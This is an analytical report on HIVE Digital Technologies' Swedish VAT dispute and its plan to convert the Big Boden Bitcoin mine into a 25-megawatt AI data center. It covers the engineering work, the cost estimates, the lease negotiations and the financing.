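5. In August, HIVE recorded a provision of SEK 822 million, or $84.7 million, for all disputed periods up to June 2026. It missed the 10 August deadline for its quarterly report because it was still working out the amount, as The Energy Mag's *HIVE Digital Technologies Delays Quarterly Report Over Swedish Tax Accrual* (2026) reported.

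The provision consists of $76.6 million in VAT, $1.5 million in tax supplements and $6.6 million in interest, which is still growing. At a 25% rate, the VAT corresponds to about $306 million of purchases. The claim is larger than the SEK 575 million that HIVE says it has paid in Swedish taxes since 2018.

Kilic told analysts that HIVE did not plan to pay, "and that is why it is a noncash charge". In fact, the charge is non-cash because HIVE has not paid yet, whatever it plans to do. Companies record a provision when they think they will probably have to pay. HIVE had said in its annual accounts that payment was not probable, although it also mentioned there that the cases had already gone through both lower courts. By August it had changed its assessment, which Darcy Daubaras, its chief financial officer, attributed to the Court of Appeal's rulings.

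### Is mining an export?

HIVE's main argument is that it sells computing power abroad. Holmes said HIVE turns hydroelectricity into computing power and exports it to Foundry, a mining pool in the United States that combines the computing power of many miners and shares out the proceeds. If Foundry pays HIVE for computing power, HIVE does have an identifiable customer. Holmes added that Paraguay's central bank treats the same activity as an export.

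This is a reasonable description of how miners earn money in practice. Pools often pay miners for the computing power they contribute, whether or not their machines find the winning answer, which looks a lot like buying a service. A Swedish company that sells services to foreign customers can reclaim its input VAT without charging them VAT. But calling HIVE's business an export doesn't settle whether this rule applies, because the agency disputes that HIVE is selling those customers a service.

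According to The Energy Mag, the agency can also look beyond the contracts to what the machines did, which company controlled them and whether the contracts matched the real operation. Holmes said that Foundry pays HIVE "in Bitcoin in Bermuda", but the companies that claimed the VAT are in Sweden. An outsider therefore can't easily tell which HIVE company sold the computing power to the pool, or who the Swedish companies' customer was. Both courts had far more evidence than Holmes gave analysts, and they sided with the agency.

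Holmes also complained that after HIVE arrived, the agency began to read the same law differently because it was "very anti-crypto". HIVE did arrive well before the disputed periods, and an unexpected bill for 2021 would be hard on any company. The complaint is weaker for later years, because HIVE knew the agency's position from December 2022, and 30 of the 55 months in dispute at Bikupa came after that. Even if the agency did change its reading, the courts have now decided that the current one is correct.

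HIVE has better support for its legal position than Holmes's remarks suggest. It cites EU guidelines, a ruling from the Swedish Council for Advance Tax Rulings, and opinions from a computer forensics expert and a Swedish professor of VAT law. It also argues that the agency has the burden of proof and hasn't met it. These arguments deserve some weight, but HIVE has presumably made most of them in court already.

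HIVE's other options are slower. It has complained to the European Commission that Swedish courts systematically refuse to send unsettled questions of EU law to the EU's Court of Justice. In August, it also said it was preparing to sue a Swedish government agency for damages. Both steps could take years, and neither would automatically cancel the tax bill.

The dispute has already changed how HIVE uses Boden. In March 2026, before the council approved the sale, HIVE said that mining in Sweden might no longer be economic and began to wind down its Bitcoin machines at Big Boden. The reasons included uncertainty about future VAT and the authorities' demand for a security deposit on the disputed tax, a demand Evertiq also reported. A Swedish miner that cannot reclaim VAT pays 25% more for machines and electricity. On a power bill of $14 million a year, that adds $3.5 million, or half of what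 mining at Boden would have earned after electricity.

### Could the claim reach the building?

Stephen Glagola, an analyst at the investment bank KBW, asked Kilic in August when HIVE might have to pay and where the money would come from. Kilic gave no date and said that paying would be a poor use of shareholders' capital. But HIVE may soon be forced to pay. An appeal does not automatically postpone a tax payment in Sweden. A company has to ask for a deferral, and the agency can demand security in return. If the Supreme Administrative Court refuses to hear the case, the lower court's rulings will stand. The Swedish Enforcement Authority, which collects unpaid debts, could then seize the subsidiaries' bank balances, equipment and other property.

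Holmes said that HIVE was buying the Boden land "in a separate entity". The tax decisions name Bikupa and Bikupa 2, and a Swedish limited company normally answers only for its own debts. If a new HIVE company buys the building with money from the parent, the agency should therefore have no direct claim on it. Bikupa never owned the building, so nobody could accuse HIVE of moving it out of the agency's reach.

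The equipment and contracts are a bigger problem. Bikupa has run the site for years and may own the transformers and cabling or hold the rights to power. If the new company paid too little for these and Bikupa later went bankrupt, the bankruptcy administrator could try to reverse the transfer. If they stayed with Bikupa, the new company might own a hangar without the power supply that makes it valuable. The separation between the two companies would also be much weaker if Bikupa owned shares in the new company, or if the new company guaranteed Bikupa's debts.

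A separate company also can't protect the group's cash if the parent decides to pay. The provision equals about 40% of the cash HIVE held at the end of June, and the same cash could help pay for the conversion. HIVE could instead let the two subsidiaries go bankrupt, but this would look bad to a Swedish customer considering a 10-year lease.

The tax agency has also proposed to deny VAT deductions to subsidiaries of Northern Data, a German company that mined cryptocurrency in Boden before moving into AI. The proposals come to about SEK 518 million, including possible penalties. Northern Data disputes them and had not recorded a provision. It also faces a criminal investigation into suspected VAT fraud. The authorities arrested four people in September 2025, but no court has found against the company. When the video platform Rumble arranged to buy Northern Data, Northern Data's main shareholder,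 Tether, committed up to $200 million to cover certain tax liabilities. A lender to the Boden project might want a similar promise from HIVE's parent company.

The conversion will create a new VAT claim. If HIVE paid 25% VAT on the full $200 million, it would need to reclaim $50 million from the tax agency it is already fighting. Its case should be much stronger than it was for mining, because a tenant that pays rent under a contract is clearly a customer. But renting out a building is normally exempt from VAT in Sweden, so HIVE would have to opt to charge VAT on the rent or show that it is selling a taxable data center service. Even if the agency accepted the claim, HIVE would have to cover the $50 million until the refund arrived.

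Before committing to Boden, a careful lender or tenant would therefore want to see:

- proof that the new company owns the property, and a list of any mortgages on it;
- power and grid contracts in the new company's name, or consent to transfer them;
- evidence that it paid Bikupa a fair price for any equipment;
- any guarantees that connect it to Bikupa's tax debt;
- advice on whether it can reclaim VAT on the conversion.

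Most of these documents are private, but the public can look up the building's owner in the land register and see whether the Supreme Administrative Court agrees to hear HIVE's appeal. If the court refuses, HIVE's next quarterly report should show whether it has paid the tax, agreed on a payment plan or left the debt with its subsidiaries.

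## Converting a Bitcoin mine into an AI data center

Big Boden already has a building and a 32-megawatt grid connection. In many places, a developer would wait years for that much power. The site lacks most of the other things an AI customer pays for, because a Bitcoin mine needs little more than cheap electricity, moving air and a modest internet connection.

### What a mine can do without

A Bitcoin miner hit by a power cut loses only the coins its machines would have earned. Mining at Boden would bring in about $2,400 an hour at August prices, and the machines could carry on as before once the power returned. An AI customer could lose more, because when thousands of GPUs train one model together, a fault in part of the building can stop all of them and wipe out any progress since the last saved copy. Leaving 10,000 GPUs idle would waste $40,000 an hour at the $4 an hour that BUZZ HPC's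 newest customer will pay for each one.

The Uptime Institute, an American advisory firm, sorts data centers into four tiers by how well they avoid such stoppages. A Tier I site has a single path for power and cooling and has to shut down for major maintenance. Tier II adds spare components. Tier III, HIVE's goal for Boden, adds a second path, so the site can keep running during that maintenance. A Tier IV site can also keep running through an unexpected failure. A Tier III site can still shut down if something breaks while its spare equipment is off for repairs.

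Datacenter Forum's *Hive converts Bitcoin facility in Sweden into AI cloud data center* (2025) describes the Boden site that HIVE was converting as a "Tier-1" data center. That label may overstate what the site has. Uptime expects even a Tier I site to have batteries and a backup generator, which Bitcoin mines usually lack, and HIVE uses the term for its operating sites in general. HIVE may therefore have to build the entire backup system.

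If the grid fails, batteries carry the load until diesel generators start. Covering all 32 megawatts would take 11 generators of 3 megawatts each, plus at least one spare. HIVE should not need a second grid connection, because Uptime treats the generators as the site's dependable source of power and the grid as a cheaper alternative. Each rack also needs two separate power routes, so that one can carry the load while technicians work on the other.

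Cooling has to change even more. A mining machine uses a few kilowatts and has its own fans, so a miner can cool a building by moving outside air through it. TheEnergyMag's *HIVE Lines Up Swedish AI Lease* reports that HIVE expects racks of up to 150 kilowatts at Boden. A 150-kilowatt rack gives off about as much heat as 40 mining machines in a single cabinet, and air cannot carry that heat away fast enough.

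HIVE therefore plans to use direct-to-chip liquid cooling. Coolant flows through metal plates on top of the processors, picks up their heat and passes it to a second loop of pipes, which leads to coolers outdoors. Fans still have to cool the other parts, such as power supplies. If those parts gave off 15% of the heat, a full rack would release over 20 kilowatts into the room, which is more than many ordinary server racks use in total. The building therefore needs both a liquid system and a strong air system, each with spare capacity.

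Liquid cooling might also help the town's plans to reuse heat, since warm water is easier to pipe to another building than warm air. The Municipality of Boden says HIVE already has similar projects in Canada.

A GB300 NVL72 rack weighs around 1.4 tonnes, which is too much for some raised floors, but Big Boden is a hangar and its ground floor may already be strong enough. Security will need more attention, because a customer will expect much stricter access control than a mine needs. At the price of HIVE's August cluster, each rack and its share of the networking costs about $6.6 million.

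The quality of Boden's fiber connections is less clear. Bitcoin miners send very little data, while an AI customer usually wants several fast lines on separate routes. On HIVE Digital Technologies' August call, Holmes said that the company's sites in Canada, Sweden and Paraguay had fast internet. But the new dark fiber (optical cable that a company lights with its own equipment) he described was in New Brunswick and Paraguay. If the telecommunications company that Kilic mentioned is part of the Boden deal, it might provide the lines there.

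### Where the 32 megawatts would go

Each GB300 NVL72 rack holds 72 GPUs, so 10,000 GPUs would fill 139 racks. At the 150-kilowatt limit, they would use:

139 racks × 150 kilowatts = 20.9 megawatts

The building must be able to power and cool each rack position up to the limit, but the racks may draw less. Server makers usually put this model's draw at 130 to 140 kilowatts, which would reduce the total to 18 to 19.5 megawatts. Depending on the racks' actual draw, roughly 4 to 7 of the 25 megawatts would be left for spare capacity and the customer's other equipment, including network switches, data storage and the servers that assign work to the GPUs.

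| Use | Power, with racks at their limit |
|---|---|
| 139 GPU racks | 20.9 MW |
| Networking, storage, other servers and headroom | 4.1 MW |
| Cooling, electrical losses, lighting and reserve | 7 MW |
| Total from the grid | 32 MW |

HIVE seems to have sized the site to hold five copies of one of its own clusters. The 2,016 GPUs in its August cloud contract fill exactly 28 racks. Those racks could use 4.2 megawatts, and Kilic allows about 5 megawatts for them. Five such clusters would contain 10,080 GPUs and use about 25 megawatts.

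The site needs 1.28 megawatts from the grid for every megawatt that reaches the customer's computers. This ratio resembles power usage effectiveness (PUE), a common measure of a data center's efficiency, but PUE is based on energy used over a whole year, while HIVE's ratio has to allow for the moment of highest demand, perhaps a hot afternoon when the batteries are also recharging. Boden is cold enough that outdoor air can cool the cooling liquid without refrigeration for most of the year, so the site's PUE could be well below 1.28. That would reduce the electricity bill, but HIVE could not lease out the capacity it saved in winter if it still needed that capacity in July.

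The 25 megawatts looks achievable by the standard of HIVE's other plans. The company expects to get 5 megawatts of critical IT load from 7 megawatts of power at a small site near Toronto's airport, a ratio of 1.4, and 100 megawatts from 130 at Iguazu in Paraguay, a ratio of 1.3. Small sites tend to be less efficient, and Paraguay is far hotter than northern Sweden. HIVE has not finished either project, so these are only planning figures.

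The rack limit could become a bigger problem later. A 10-year lease would probably outlast the first set of GPUs, and newer racks use more power. In 2025, Nvidia announced a 2027 rack design that needs about 600 kilowatts. The customer could use the same 25 megawatts for fewer, denser racks, but only if the pipes and power lines at each position could handle the load. Installing that capacity now would raise HIVE's costs, while adding it later could require closing part of the data center for months.

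### From 2,000 GPUs to 10,000

In October 2025, HIVE planned to use 2,000 GPUs of its own. Eight months later, it planned for as many as 10,000 GPUs owned by the customer. The second plan seems to be an expansion of the first, though the two may be for different buildings.

Kilic's August figures support this. Kilic counted 325 megawatts of critical IT load across five sites in Canada and Sweden, including 240 at the large project near Toronto, 50 in New Brunswick, 5 at the airport site and 25 at Big Boden. That leaves 5 megawatts for HIVE's other site in Boden, which is what 2,000 GPUs need by Kilic's rule of thumb.

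Ownership also makes the smaller Boden building seem more likely to be the site of the AI data center. Datacenter Forum reported in October 2025 that HIVE had secured power and land at three locations for its AI plans. At the time, HIVE owned the smaller building but was still a tenant at Big Boden, the 32-megawatt site. The main evidence for Big Boden is that Datacenter Forum's article includes a photograph of it, but a news outlet may use whatever picture it has.

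In October 2025 HIVE said that engineering and design were complete, but little of that work may be usable now. A design for the smaller building is of little use at Big Boden, and if HIVE meant a design for Big Boden, the engineers had to start again for five times as many GPUs.

### The order of the work

Design begins with a document, usually called a basis of design, that sets out how much power the site must deliver, how much backup equipment it needs and what temperatures it must withstand. Engineers then produce drawings that contractors can price. The customer influences the design because its racks determine where the pipes and cables go. HIVE can do much of the design before it signs the lease, but it could have to redo some of that work if the customer changes its equipment late.

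HIVE or its contractor then has to order the equipment that takes longest to arrive, such as transformers, switchgear and generators. Delivery can take a year or more. Boden already has a grid connection, so HIVE does not have to build a new substation there, whereas it is building one in Paraguay. Ordering before the lease is signed could save months, but HIVE might end up with equipment that no customer wants. Kilic said in August that HIVE might use equity to pay for equipment with long delivery times at some of its data centers.

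While they wait, contractors can clear out the mining equipment and prepare the building. Since HIVE is ending its mining there, they shouldn't have to work around thousands of running machines. Outside, they need to dig trenches for cables and pour concrete for the generators and coolers. Boden is close to the Arctic Circle, and frozen ground makes this work slower and more expensive in winter.

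The electrical and cooling work can overlap. Electricians install the two power routes and the batteries while pipefitters connect the rack positions to the outdoor coolers. The pipefitters have to flush the pipes thoroughly, because dirt can block the narrow channels in the plates that cool the chips. The outdoor pipes also need protection from freezing, especially if the customer fills the building slowly and there is little heat to keep the pipes warm.

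Engineers then test the systems separately and together. With large electric heaters standing in for the computers, they cut the grid power and check that the batteries and generators take over. They also switch off individual pumps and power routes to see whether the site keeps running, as Tier III requires. Problems found at this stage can be expensive to fix because most of the equipment is already in place.

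The customer can start bringing in its racks at handover. Connecting 139 of them to power, coolant and a shared network takes time, and the customer must have ordered its GPUs early enough. HIVE could hand over the building in parts. It has designed New Brunswick in two phases and the large Toronto project in three. A 5-megawatt section at Boden could hold a cluster of 2,000 GPUs.

### Is $200 million a realistic price?

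HIVE's estimate of $200 million comes to $8 million per megawatt of critical IT load, or $20,000 per GPU the building could hold. The customer would spend more than four times as much on the GPUs.

In August, Kilic put the cost of converting the 5-megawatt Toronto airport site at about $40 million. That is $8 million per megawatt, the same as for Boden, which is five times as large. Larger projects usually cost less per megawatt because the costs of control systems, security and design do not grow in proportion to size. HIVE may have used the same rule of thumb for both sites, or Boden may have extra costs that cancel out the savings. The Toronto figure does little to confirm the Boden one, because it comes from the same company and neither conversion is finished.

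Other miners' projects are a better test. They include Riot's retrofit for AMD and Galaxy Digital's conversion of its Helios mine in Texas for the cloud provider CoreWeave. In 2025, Galaxy borrowed $1.4 billion for the first 133 megawatts and said the loan covered 80% of the cost, which implies a total of $1.75 billion.

| Project | Critical IT load | Cost | Cost per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riot, for AMD | 25 MW | $89.8 million | $3.6 million |
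| HIVE, Toronto airport (estimate) | 5 MW | $40 million | $8 million |
| HIVE, Boden (estimate) | 25 MW | $200 million | $8 million |
| Galaxy, Helios, first phase | 133 MW | $1.75 billion | $13.2 million |

Boden would cost $90 million at Riot's cost per megawatt and $329 million at Galaxy's. The range is wide partly because companies count different things. One budget may include backup generators, a new substation, interest during construction or a reserve for unexpected costs, and another may leave them out. Riot may also have started with a more suitable building, or had a customer that needed less backup power.

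Boden's cost probably belongs in the upper half of this range, because HIVE is converting a mine and wants Tier III reliability and liquid cooling for some of the densest racks on the market. The site's existing grid connection and solid building should keep the cost below Galaxy's. Therefore, $200 million is a reasonable planning figure, but the project is more likely to go over it than under it.

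A 25% overrun would raise the cost to $250 million. HIVE's yearly operating income from the site would then fall to 16–18% of the cost, if the customer paid for the electricity. Exchange rates are another risk, since HIVE would presumably pay Swedish contractors in kronor. If the krona rose 10% against the dollar, work that costs $200 million today would cost $220 million.

In August, Kilic described HIVE's estimate as the capital cost of getting Big Boden to 25 megawatts, but did not say whether it included a reserve, taxes or interest. The estimate will become more reliable once a contractor agrees to a price.

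### How long the conversion could take

In October 2025, HIVE said that a conversion like the one in Boden typically takes 9 months, compared with 3 years for a new data center. W.Media reported that construction was due to start in the last quarter of 2025, so a 9-month conversion would have finished between July and September 2026.

HIVE missed that schedule, whichever building the schedule was for. In August 2026, Kilic still counted both Boden sites as projects for the next two years. The Toronto airport site was late too. According to Datacenter Forum, HIVE's data center in Toronto was due to host 2,000 GPUs in 2026, but in August Kilic was still discussing the cost of converting the airport site.

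HIVE has done better at installing GPUs. In October 2025, it expected to have about 6,000 in operation by 2026, and it had about 5,500 by August, with more due before the end of the year. But it has relied heavily on Bell's finished data centers for this growth. Kilic also pointed to the 300 megawatts that HIVE built in Paraguay in six months. HIVE built those sites fast, but they were for mining and needed none of the duplicate power routes or liquid-cooled GPU racks planned for Boden.

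Other projects suggest that 9 months is possible but optimistic. Riot planned to deliver AMD's first 25 megawatts within about five months of announcing the contract. Galaxy signed its first lease with CoreWeave in March 2025 and planned to start handing over space in the first half of 2026, roughly 9 to 15 months later. Another miner, Core Scientific, fell behind in 2025 on a data center for CoreWeave in Denton, Texas. Bad weather delayed the concrete work by about two months, design changes added to the delay, and CoreWeave had to lower its revenue forecast for the year.

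The need for an environmental permit for backup generators could delay the Boden project. EU rules require one for sites that can burn fuel at a rate of 50 megawatts or more. Diesel generators turn about 40% of their fuel's energy into electricity, so enough of them to supply 32 megawatts would burn fuel at a rate of about 80 megawatts. HIVE would probably need a permit, which can take a year or longer in Sweden. It could stay below the limit by backing up only part of the site, but then not all 25 megawatts would be Tier III.

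If HIVE signs the lease at the end of 2026 and everything goes well, a 9-month conversion would finish around September 2027. Given the liquid cooling, the equipment HIVE still has to order and its record with earlier dates, 12 to 18 months seems more realistic. The conversion would then finish between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2028, still within the two-year target Kilic gave in August for developing HIVE's Canadian and Swedish sites.

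HIVE itself gave no timetable for the conversion when it announced the purchase of the building in June, as The Energy Mag reported.

### Signs of progress at the site

By August HIVE had engaged a builder that, according to Kilic, makes Tier III data centers and some Tier IV ones, which is useful experience. A fit test had also been completed, by which Kilic probably meant a "test fit", an architect's check of whether a tenant's equipment will fit into a building. This is an early part of the design and involves no construction.

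The builder may also have spent its nine months on drawings and cost estimates, without a contract to build anything. Kilic did not mention a construction contract, permits or equipment orders for Boden on the August call. The lender's inspection reported in November was a step toward financing the work.

HIVE tends to publicize physical progress. In Paraguay, it finished the groundwork for a substation over the summer and showed investors a photograph of a new transformer a week after delivery. A similar photograph from Boden would be better evidence of progress than another statement that the project is advancing.

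A construction contract with a named builder, a fixed price and a completion date would be even stronger evidence. It would also show whether the $200 million estimate is accurate. Permits are easier for outsiders to check, because Swedish authorities generally have to release official documents on request. Boden's municipality handles building permits, and any application to run a large set of generators would create separate records.

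The clearest sign of progress before the lease is signed would be an order for transformers, switchgear or generators. Kilic told analysts that accepted purchase orders were "so critical" for HIVE's GPU clusters because they put the hardware into production and led to a shipping date. The same is true of the equipment for Boden. An order before the lease would also mean that HIVE was confident enough in its customer to risk its own money.

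## Turning the letter of intent into a binding lease

HIVE would take a risk by ordering equipment for Boden now, because the customer can still walk away. TheEnergyMag's report on the June letter of intent gives the size and maximum length of the lease, but no rent, start date or division of running costs. It also mentions no exclusivity period, when both sides promise not to negotiate with anyone else. Letters of intent often include such a promise, which is usually binding even if the rest of the letter is not. Without one, the customer can use HIVE's offer to seek a better one from another landlord.

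HIVE could probably recover very little if the customer left before signing a lease. Swedish courts can order a company that negotiated in bad faith to pay the other side's wasted costs, but generally not the rent the other side had hoped to earn.

### What is known about the customer

HIVE has not explained the role of the telecommunications company that Kilic mentioned in August. Basis Desk's November summary mentions only the Swedish technology company, which it calls "investment-grade" in one place and "enterprise-grade" in another. The second is a marketing term unrelated to credit.

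Investment-grade ratings run from AAA down to BBB-. A company rated BBB- is one downgrade away from losing investment-grade status, and 10 years is a long time to keep it. Outsiders can't check the rating until HIVE names the customer.

The company that signs the lease may also differ from the one with the credit rating. Large groups often rent property through subsidiaries, and a landlord can't normally collect a subsidiary's unpaid rent from its parent without a guarantee. If the telecommunications company is a second tenant, a lender will ask whether each tenant is responsible for the whole rent or only for its own share.

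### Termination, deposits and covenants

According to Basis Desk, the two sides were still negotiating termination, deposits and covenants in November.

The termination terms determine how much of the 10 years HIVE can count on. The customer will want the right to leave if HIVE delivers late or the site keeps failing, and perhaps also if it needs less computing than it expected. HIVE will want to allow as few exits as possible. A lender will worry most that the customer could leave while HIVE still owes money. BUZZ HPC's October loan covered 80% of its project's cost, according to HIVE Digital Technologies. At Boden, 80% would be $160 million. If HIVE repaid that evenly over 10 years and the customer left after five, HIVE would still owe $80 million. A termination fee of at least that much would protect the lender, and the fee could fall by $16 million a year along with the debt. Lenders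 also tend to ask for a chance to fix a landlord's failures themselves before the tenant can cancel.

A large deposit could help HIVE pay for the conversion. HIVE's newest cloud customer is putting down 10% of its contract's value. On a $450 million lease, 10% would be $45 million, slightly more than the $40 million that HIVE would have to add to a $160 million loan. But colocation deposits can be much smaller. On HIVE's August call, Kilic said the company's own deposits for space in Bell's data centers were in the single-digit millions. An investment-grade tenant can also argue that its rating is security enough. It may not want to pay a deposit to a landlord whose subsidiaries owe $84.7 million in disputed tax, unless the money is held in a blocked account that HIVE can draw on only as contractors finish each stage. The lender will also want a claim on the deposit.

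Covenants are promises about what each side will do while the lease runs. The customer could promise to provide extra security if it loses its investment-grade rating, and promise not to transfer the lease to a financially weaker company without HIVE's consent. HIVE could promise to insure the building, limit its debt and keep the company that owns the site separate from the two subsidiaries in the tax dispute. The lender will want to approve any changes to the lease. In return, the customer will probably ask the lender to let it stay if HIVE defaults and the lender takes over the building.

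### What else the lease has to settle

Neither side has published its position on the remaining terms, but their interests are fairly easy to work out.

| Term | HIVE's likely aim | The customer's likely aim | A lender's likely aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 fixed years | A shorter commitment with options to extend | A lease that outlasts the loan |
| Start of the rent | The day HIVE hands over the space | The day its computers can run at full power | A fixed latest date |
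| Late delivery | Low penalties with a cap | Compensation and a right to leave | Penalties that the builder has to cover |
| Uptime | Small credits against the rent | Large credits, and an exit after repeated failures | A cap on credits and few exits |
| Rent increases | Increases that keep up with costs | Low, predictable increases | Increases fixed in advance |
| Currency | The currency of its debt | The currency of its income | The currency of the loan |
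| Renewal | Market rent | An option at a known rent | Full repayment before the first term ends |

A lease of "up to 10 years" could commit the customer to only the first five. If HIVE earned $39 million to $44 million a year from the site after running costs, it would make $195 million to $220 million in five years. That is about what the conversion costs before interest, so HIVE's profit would depend on the customer choosing to stay.

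Late delivery may be the hardest of these points, because a delay would cost the customer far more than it would cost HIVE. HIVE writes off its own GPUs over four years. At that rate, $900 million of chips lose almost $19 million in value a month, five times the monthly rent. A few rent-free months would hardly satisfy a customer whose chips sat unused, but HIVE could not afford to cover the whole loss. A common compromise is a daily penalty up to a cap, followed by a right to cancel after a final date. HIVE has already missed one schedule for converting a data center in Boden, so the customer has good reason to insist on an early final date.

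Uptime raises a similar problem. The industry often associates Tier III with 99.982% availability, which allows about 1.6 hours of downtime a year. The rent at Boden would come to about $5,100 an hour, while leaving 10,000 GPUs idle would waste around $40,000 an hour, so refunding the rent for each lost hour would cover little of the customer's loss. The customer will care more about being able to end the lease after repeated failures, but lenders worry about that kind of exit.

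Swedish leases often tie the rent to consumer prices. If the rent started at $45 million and inflation averaged 2%, the customer would pay about $54 million in the tenth year, compared with nearly $59 million if the lease raised the rent by a fixed 3% a year. Exchange rates could matter just as much. If HIVE collected kronor but owed dollars, a 10% fall in the krona would cut a $45 million rent to $40.5 million but leave the debt unchanged. HIVE could avoid most of this risk by borrowing in the same currency as the rent.

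Under Swedish law, a landlord that refuses without good reason to renew a lease on business premises generally owes the tenant at least a year's rent in compensation, unless the tenant has waived this right. If the rule applies to the Boden contract, HIVE will probably ask for a waiver.

### Cheaper debt as a reason to wait

Kilic says HIVE is taking time because it wants a lease that lenders will like. In August, Kilic said HIVE was in talks with two lenders and wanted lease terms that would let it at least aim for an investment-grade bond. The alternative is a high-yield bond, which pays more interest because its buyers take more risk.

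The reasoning is sound. HIVE is a loss-making Bitcoin miner, so lenders would charge it higher interest. But if the customer has a strong credit rating and can't easily cancel the lease, a lender can rely on the customer's rent instead of HIVE's other income. The lender still has to trust HIVE to finish the building, because the rent doesn't start until then.

BUZZ HPC pays 9% on its October loan. If a strict lease let HIVE borrow $160 million for Boden at 6% instead, it would save $4.8 million in the first year and about $26 million over 10 years as it paid off the debt. Each month of delay would cost HIVE at most $3.75 million in rent, so it could spend about seven extra months on the lease before the lost rent outweighed the savings, if the extra time did lead to the better loan.

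The customer gains nothing from HIVE's lower interest bill, so it may want a lower rent in exchange for giving up its exits. The first-year saving of $4.8 million equals $16 per kilowatt of monthly rent, so HIVE could cut the rent from $150 to $134 in the first year and be no worse off. A lease that is excellent for HIVE's lenders could therefore bring in about $40 million a year, less than the $45 million HIVE has told investors to expect.

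### The missed September target

HIVE had apparently not announced a lease by early December, two months after its own target and more than five months after the letter of intent.

Some of the evidence supports Kilic's explanation. Termination, deposits and covenants are among the terms lenders study most closely, and a lender had sent a consultant to the site. HIVE also had a strong reason to hurry. Kilic argued in August that investors would value the company more highly once it signed the lease, and its market value has since fallen from about $800 million to about $490 million. HIVE could have pushed for a quick lease on weaker terms if it had only wanted good news for its shareholders.

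The parties may also fail to agree. Kilic told analysts in August that HIVE was only fine-tuning the contract. Three months later, the two sides had not settled when the customer could leave or how much it would pay up front. Both terms matter because they determine how committed the customer is. The lenders may have asked for terms the customer does not want to accept. The customer may also be less sure of HIVE than it was in June. HIVE has since recorded the Swedish tax provision and lost much of its market value, and it still has to find about $200 million for the building.

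Only HIVE has explained the delay, and it would be unlikely to tell investors if the talks were going badly. Five months is not an unusual time to negotiate a 10-year contract for a building that still needs major work. But the financing argument will become less convincing if the same terms are still open when HIVE reports its December quarter, probably in February.

### What happened to other companies' letters

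Galaxy Digital's site in Texas shows how well a non-binding deal can turn out. In November 2024, Galaxy announced a non-binding term sheet, similar to a letter of intent, with a large unnamed cloud company. Less than five months later, it signed a 15-year lease with CoreWeave for the first 133 megawatts. By August 2025, CoreWeave had committed to all the power then approved for the site.

Applied Digital, which used to build data centers mainly for Bitcoin miners, had to wait much longer. In April 2024, it announced a letter of intent for 400 megawatts in Ellendale, North Dakota, with an unnamed American "hyperscaler", a term for the largest cloud companies. The letter included an exclusivity period, but no lease followed that year. In June 2025, Applied Digital leased 250 megawatts at the site to CoreWeave, which took the other 150 megawatts in August. CoreWeave also calls itself a hyperscaler,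 so it could have been the company in the letter. In that case, the deal took almost 14 months, and the first lease covered over a third less capacity than the letter. Otherwise, the letter did not lead to a lease and Applied Digital found another tenant.

A similar outcome at Boden would be disappointing for HIVE but not a disaster, because a building with a 32-megawatt grid connection would still be attractive to other AI companies. HIVE would lose time, though, and might have to redo some of the design for the new customer's equipment. A 14-month wait from June 2026 would push the lease to August 2027, and a conversion of 12 to 18 months would end between August 2028 and early 2029.

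HIVE's older letter of intent in Boden, to supply heat to Agtira's greenhouse, also seems to have led nowhere, although much less money was at stake and the greenhouse depended on other companies too.

These cases are weak evidence of how often letters of intent become leases. Companies have good reason to publicize a letter that becomes a lease and to stay quiet about one that lapses, and many miners announce nothing until they have signed a lease.

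### When a stronger company guarantees the rent

A tenant without a good credit rating can sometimes get a financially stronger company to guarantee its rent. Google has done this for Fluidstack, a young cloud company that rents space from several Bitcoin miners.

In August 2025, the miner TeraWulf signed 10-year leases worth $6.7 billion with Fluidstack for about 360 megawatts in New York State. Google guaranteed about $3.2 billion of that. The next month, another miner, Cipher Mining, signed a 10-year, $3 billion lease with Fluidstack, and Google guaranteed $1.4 billion of it. In return, Google received the right to buy about 14% of TeraWulf and 5% of Cipher.

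Google guaranteed slightly less than half of each project's rent, but this was enough to match the money the miners borrowed. TeraWulf sold $3.2 billion of bonds for its project, and Cipher sold $1.4 billion. The guarantees let two fairly small miners borrow more than they could have on Fluidstack's credit, but they mainly protected the lenders. If Fluidstack stopped paying, the miners' shareholders could still lose most of the profit they expected. The debt was not especially cheap either, since TeraWulf paid 7.75% interest.

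HIVE should not need an outside guarantor at Boden if the investment-grade company signs the lease itself. If a subsidiary signs, HIVE will need a guarantee from the parent. A $160 million guarantee would cover all of an 80% loan, but only a little over a third of the rent due over 10 years.

### How to tell that the lease is signed

HIVE's announcement of a signed lease should include the lease's length and total value, as Kilic promised in August. HIVE gave both for the cloud contract it signed that month, and The Block reported them the same day. HIVE does not have to name the customer. On 1 December, Hut 8 (2026) announced an 18-year lease worth $7.2 billion, and the headline described the tenant only as a developer of frontier AI models.

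A securities filing would be better evidence of a binding lease than news headlines, as the mistaken report of a signed lease in June showed. HIVE reports important news to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on Form 8-K, as American companies do. A company that signs a major contract outside its ordinary business has to report it on this form within four business days, under the heading "Entry into a Material Definitive Agreement". The requirement does not apply to non-binding letters. HIVE could argue that leasing data centers is now part of its ordinary business, but a $450 million contract would be hard to treat as routine for a company worth about $490 million.

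Even a signed lease can contain conditions. The customer might be bound only if HIVE raises the money or gets its permits by a certain date. Investors should check what follows the words "subject to" in the announcement, and whether the customer can cancel without paying a fee.

A non-refundable deposit would show that the customer has put its own money at risk. HIVE disclosed the $35 million deposit for its cloud contract on the day it announced the deal, so if it announces the Boden lease without mentioning a deposit, the customer has probably agreed to pay little or nothing in advance.

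## Raising the $200 million

HIVE could borrow against a signed lease, but it would have to pay its builders long before the customer paid any rent. The conversion would cost $200 million, about 40% of HIVE's market value at the November share price. If lenders covered 80% of that cost, as they did for BUZZ HPC's GPUs in October, HIVE would still need to find $40 million itself.

### What HIVE has and what it owes

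HIVE held $208 million in cash at the end of June, up from about $23 million three months earlier. Daubaras told analysts on HIVE's August call that the increase came mainly from selling exchangeable notes and new shares. HIVE also had about $22 million in digital currencies and other investments, and about $143 million in short-term liabilities. Its cash balance has probably fallen since, because it has been paying for GPUs. The Swedish VAT claim could cost it another $84.7 million.

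Since April, HIVE has sold $245 million of exchangeable notes and arranged to borrow $129 million for GPUs. Together these debts equal about three quarters of its market value. With the VAT claim, the total is $459 million, almost as much as HIVE's shares were worth in November.

HIVE is also losing money, with net losses of $142.9 million in the June quarter and $78.7 million in the September quarter. Most of this came from non-cash charges. The September loss included the $31.2 million write-down of mining machines. The remaining $47.5 million is less than the $53.7 million of depreciation HIVE recorded in the June quarter, so if depreciation was similar in the September quarter, HIVE made a few million dollars that quarter before these charges.

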